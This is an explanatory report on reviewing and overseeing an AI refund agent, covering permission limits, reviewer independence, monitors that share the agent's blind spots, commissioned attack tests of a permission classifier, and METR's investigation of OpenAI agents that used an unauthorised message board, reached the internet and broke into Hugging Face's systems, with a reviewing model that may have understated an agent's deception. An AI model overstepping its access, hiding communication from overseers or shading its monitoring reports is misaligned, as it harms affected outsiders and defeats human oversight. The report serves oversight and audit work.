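The remaining option is to require a person's approval for irreversible steps. The survey recommends that the request describe the actual effect, such as "pay $45 to the original card for order 1183, which already has one refund," rather than just ask "continue?" The cost rule for human checks implies that approval suits rare and very costly actions, not every one of the retailer's thousands of small refunds. Surapani and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with narrow credentials for reading, automatic checks for medium-risk actions, and a person's approval for payments and deletions. The retailer would have to depart from this advice and rely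 on caps and the monitor for most of its payments.

### How much is too much

Some permissions are plainly excessive. If the refund agent does all its work without the ability to change prices, it shouldn't have that ability, and nobody needs to estimate a risk to see this. Permissions that are useful and dangerous at the same time are harder to judge. A limit on one of them is worth having if:

yearly chance of the incident × loss the limit would prevent > yearly cost of the limit

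The cap of 40 refunds an hour reduces the largest possible hourly loss from $720,000 to $8,000. If the cap costs $1,000 a year in upkeep and delayed refunds, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of such an incident is above about 0.14% a year. The restriction on the order tool costs $36,000 a year. If it would prevent a leak of customer data costing $500,000, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that leak is above 7.2% a year.

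Nobody has measured these probabilities for agents like the retailer's. Reports of deleted databases don't show how many similar agents ran for a year without an incident. Experiments with simulated tools measure which actions agents choose, but not the later consequences. Surapani and colleagues find no agreed criteria even for judging whether a least-privilege mechanism works well, and propose counting false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks it prevents.

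This hardly matters for the cap, because almost any plausible estimate would justify it, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the chance of a leak for the order tool is 1% a year or 10%. The reviewer can calculate the 7.2% and challenge the assumptions behind it, but the decision belongs to the manager who would answer for the leak. The reviewer should ask that manager to record the estimate and the reason for it.

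## Whether the reviewer is independent and can force changes

The manager accountable for a customer data leak may also have promised to launch the refund agent by Christmas. If she alone estimates the chance of a leak, she has a reason to choose 1% over 10%. Effective challenge is supposed to correct for this by using a reviewer who has expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made.

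### Skill in the business and the technology

A reviewer of the refund agent has to understand both refund fraud and system credentials, and few people do. An engineer can confirm that the payment system enforces a $300 limit but may not know whether $300 is sensible. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that automatic checks do not solve this problem, because each one compares a system with a stated requirement, and only the people the system is for can decide whether that requirement is right. Ghanem accepts that this could stop being true if governance rules or machine reasoning change.

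Outsiders also lack local knowledge. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The investigators kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and thought it referred to a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, according to a footnote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

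The retailer can test a reviewer's skill the way it tests its checkers, by planting faults. It could give her a copy of the deployment with five known defects, such as a refund tool with no upper limit and a test set with no disputed cases, and count how many she finds in two days. Five defects are too few to estimate precisely what share she would catch, but if she finds only one, she probably needs a second reviewer to work with her.

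### Freedom from the builder's interests

The Federal Reserve's guidance lists misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models as an example of a conflict of interest. At the retailer, the reviewer might report to the head of the agent project or earn a bonus if it launches on time. A consultant would not earn that bonus but would want the retailer to renew the contract next year.

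IEEE 1012, an older standard for checking software, divides independence into three parts, which Ghanem lists as technical, managerial and financial. For the refund agent, technical independence would mean the reviewer runs her own tests and doesn't just read the team's results. Managerial independence would mean the team doesn't set her scope or deadline. Financial independence would mean the team doesn't control her funding. A reviewer can ask for all three before she starts, and a refusal is worth recording.

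### Power to delay or stop a release

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which people had evidence of a problem but could not get others to act on it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed, and by 11 July, about six weeks after the first warning, agents were breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

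OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The retailer faces a similar choice about its launch. If the launch goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, a busy or intimidated reviewer approves it by doing nothing. Requiring her signature is safer because the launch waits until she acts, but it lets a slow reviewer hold up a good product. A reasonable compromise is to require her signature, give her a deadline, and let one named executive overrule her in writing.

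Some findings should stop the launch without discussion. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes a short list of faults that strengths elsewhere cannot offset, including unrestricted access to customer funds and an untested emergency stop. The retailer could put both on its own list and add a missing log as a third. The list is much easier to agree on well before the launch than in the week before it.

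The reviewer can test whether reviews have the power to force changes by asking when one last delayed or changed a release. If none of the last 40 did, either the teams fixed every problem beforehand or the reviews had no effect. The early drafts of a few reviews should show which.

### Four kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | Access | Incentives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal second team | The retailer's own settings, logs and staff | Same employer, and often the same deadline | Can block a launch if management has given it that right |
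| Paid outside tester | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the next contract | Makes recommendations, and may be free to publish |
| Public institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share, unless a law requires more | Nothing to sell, but may need developers' cooperation | Can publish and advise the government |
| Statutory auditor | Whatever the law entitles it to see | The audited company may choose and pay it | Reports breaches that a regulator can act on |

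Public institutes such as UK AISI focus on the most capable models and are unlikely to examine a refund agent, so in practice the retailer chooses between its own staff and a paid outside reviewer.

Even the internal team's access is limited, because the supplier owns much of the agent. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still treats validating the product as an important part of managing the risk. The retailer can't inspect how its supplier trained the monitor, but it can test the monitor on 1,000 past refunds with known outcomes and count the mistakes.

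### When the reviewer's tool shares the agent's weaknesses

No one can read 10,000 transcripts a month, so a reviewer will probably use a language model to read most of them. If the agent runs on the same model, both may misinterpret the same messages. For example, if the agent confuses two order numbers, the reviewing model could make the same mistake and rate the agent's work favourably.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure this. Let b be the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake on a particular request, and t the chance that the tool would miss that mistake. Both vary from one request to another. If, for any given request, the two failures are otherwise unrelated, then across all requests:

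escape rate = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the agent and the tool tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests are hard, perhaps because the customer mentions several orders.

| Requests | Number | Harmful actions | Tool's miss rate | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 40 | 5% | 2 |
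| Hard | 1,000 | 60 | 55% | 33 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 10% on average | 35 |

The tool misses 35 of the agent's 100 harmful actions, which cost $7,000, because most of the agent's errors occur where the tool is weakest. If the retailer planted errors evenly across all its requests, the tool would miss 10% of those errors. The retailer would expect it to miss only ten of the 100 harmful actions, at a cost of $2,000 if nothing else stopped them.

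Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, compares the two results:

ρ = observed escape rate ÷ (agent's error rate × tool's miss rate on planted errors)

The ratio here is 0.35% ÷ (1% × 10%), or 3.5. A value of 1 would mean the agent and the tool fail independently, and a value below 1 would mean the tool is particularly good at catching this agent's errors.

A high ρ does not prove that a shared model is the cause, because some requests are hard for people and AI systems alike. Researchers showed in the 1980s that even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. To isolate the effect of the shared model, the reviewer would have to run a second tool that doesn't use that model on the same errors and compare the two ratios.

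Buying the second tool from another supplier may help less than the retailer expects. Ghanem points out that suppliers train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on a common base model. Ordinary software is more independent where it can do the check. A database query for orders with two refunds will find every one, no matter how persuasive the customer was, but it won't find other problems.

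Ghanem's article contains no new experiment, and its four main claims are untested hypotheses:

1. A builder and a checker from the same model family will have a ρ above 1, especially for errors of meaning.
2. Suppliers' names will predict ρ poorly compared with measured overlap in data, model lineage and training.
3. People will judge more independently if they record their view before seeing the machine's.
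4. When there are many actions, auditing a sample within firm limits will catch more errors than having people approve each one.

Two studies provide related evidence for the first. Ghanem cites a preprint in which coding agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs often failed together, particularly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. In another, a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. These studies concern software, so they suggest the direction of the effect at the retailer but not its size.

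Measuring ρ is also expensive. Finding 100 of the agent's own errors means checking about a month of actions, which costs $40,000. Even with those and 100 planted errors, a result of 3.5 would have a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.7. The retailer could instead use errors that came to light later, but this would leave out the errors nobody noticed, which may be the ones the agent and the tool share.

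METR's investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When they asked a second copy to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. They saw no specific evidence that either copy did this on purpose, but could not rule out deliberate deception elsewhere in the analysis.

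### What a commissioned test can show

Outside testing by Apollo Research led Anthropic to strengthen the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, with recommendations. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the classifier on the attacks it had withheld.

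The fall in misses from 12% to 7% covers both sets of attacks. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the withheld attacks, but the classifier now caught half of those it had previously missed and missed 2% of those it had previously caught. If it originally missed 120 out of every 1,000, it would now catch 60 of those and miss about 18 others, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied.

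Only Anthropic reports miss rates. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), published almost four weeks before Anthropic's article, gives none and describes the pilot as a way to develop the method. Apollo sells a monitoring product and invites other developers to commission similar work. It therefore has reasons to find faults, which demonstrate its skill, and to keep its clients happy. Neither company says in its article whether Anthropic paid for the pilot. Apollo was also, to some extent, testing its own advice, though the unseen attacks limit how generous its verdict could be.

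When a company pays for a test and publishes the result itself, a reader can usually believe the number, because the tester could contradict a false one. But the reader can't tell whether there were other tests. If each test has an even chance of producing a flattering result, a company that commissions four and publishes only the best has a 94% chance of publishing a flattering one. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but because a supplier could, a reviewer should ask how many tests it commissioned and whether the testers were free to publish bad results.

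A company has a reason to leave out unflattering details, so the ones it includes deserve more trust than flattering ones. For example, Anthropic revealed that its repair caused new misses, though it did not have to.

A rival's score needs more careful interpretation. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded in auto mode, against 5.83% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex's score gives the zero some context by showing that the attacks could work on a current product. But with the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's model and almost never against Anthropic's. Codex's checks therefore cut successful attacks by about 70%, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. The test is good evidence that Anthropic's models resisted these attacks better, but it provides little evidence about which company has the better permission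 system, even though it appeared in an article about auto mode.

Anthropic also chose the rival, the tester and the publication date. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the protections built into each company's own connection. OpenAI's model ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Anthropic's at the "high" setting, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If OpenAI had commissioned the test, it might have made different, defensible choices.

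Twenty days after Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result of zero, because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed list of scenarios, while Rehberger could try any attack he wanted. A company deciding whether to rely on auto mode needs both kinds of evidence, but a supplier's announcement is likely to include only the results from fixed scenarios.

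### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's work on the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed recent example of outsiders investigating an AI company from within. Two METR staff members and a collaborator from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

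The investigation was originally planned as a single two-day visit. On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by the much simpler rule of whether the agent had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say the later visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have relied on the transcripts OpenAI first selected.

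They still faced several limits:

- They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.
- OpenAI set the dates they could examine.
- The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned repairs were adequate.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.

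The investigators stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reviewer at a retailer could include a similar statement when lawyers want to cut something from her findings. This arrangement is better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post for OpenAI's approval.

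METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Few paid auditors are as frank about their incentives, and a reader should assume that others face the same pressure.

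Shortly before the first visit, METR had listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and the interviews. OpenAI could have refused even this access because, as Platformer points out, its cooperation was voluntary.

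By the time both reports appeared on 26 August, OpenAI had begun making changes. It now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said it was isolating its test environments more strictly and clarifying who can stop a run. OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation, but it's hard to say how many of the changes drew on it too. Because the changes were outside the scope of METR's investigation, METR's report contains no independent evidence that they work.

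### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest in making outside review compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large developer of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's safety framework provisions. The auditor must report whether the developer complied (DLA Piper, 2026). California and New York regulate the same developers but do not require this audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

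Illinois SB 315 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins. A summary of the law by the technology reseller Carahsoft adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor still has an interest in being rehired the next year.

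The law addresses catastrophic risks. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through particular kinds of incident, such as help with making weapons. A faulty refund is not that kind of incident, and even with no hourly cap, the refund agent would need more than five weeks of continuous $300 refunds to lose $1 billion.

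California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official digest. The state must set up a public register of them by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must not work for a client if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must give the client a signed statement that the audit followed the law, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

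Earlier versions of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently seek a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. A California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier version did not require audits or prescribe how to carry them out, and the final digest describes no duty to commission one. If the retailer hires an outside reviewer in California after 2028, it should check whether the work counts as a covered audit.

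At the federal level, the only commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and which no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Neither state law nor the accord requires a company to get a review of each agent it deploys. A favourable audit of the developer would also reveal little about the refund agent, because the retailer set the agent's limits and threshold and created its tests.

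### Outside or inside

Outside review can be quick. Apollo's pilot took two weeks and led to a measurable repair. But METR's experience partly supports critics who call outside review slow and superficial. The investigators needed three visits, misunderstood a basic term until the last one, and left most of the reading to a model they did not fully trust. An annual audit of an agent may also be out of date as soon as the supplier updates the model.

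The argument against internal review is that colleagues give in to deadlines and to senior people. OpenAI's missed warnings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because its account describes information that failed to reach the right people and doesn't mention anyone suppressing it. An outsider who found the same message board in May might not have reached those people either. None of these cases compares an internal and an outside review of the same deployment, so the argument rests mostly on what is known about incentives.

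When an agent changes every few weeks, the internal team has to do most of the reviewing, because nobody else is there. An outside reviewer is more useful for checking that team. Once a year, she could repeat part of a randomly chosen review, plant a few faults to see whether the team finds them, and read the objections that managers overruled. She should report to the board, and her fee should not depend on what she finds.

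Ten days of the reviewer's work at $1,500 a day would cost the retailer $15,000. If her only finding was that the alert threshold should be 0.3 instead of 0.8, and someone made that change, the retailer would gain about $3,200 a month and recover her fee in under five months.

The argument for having an outsider review the agent before launch is strongest when people outside the company would bear the harm. The retailer loses its own money on a bad refund, so even a reviewer who thinks only of the company has a reason to care. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, much of the harm falls on someone who had no say in the launch, just as Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's evaluations.
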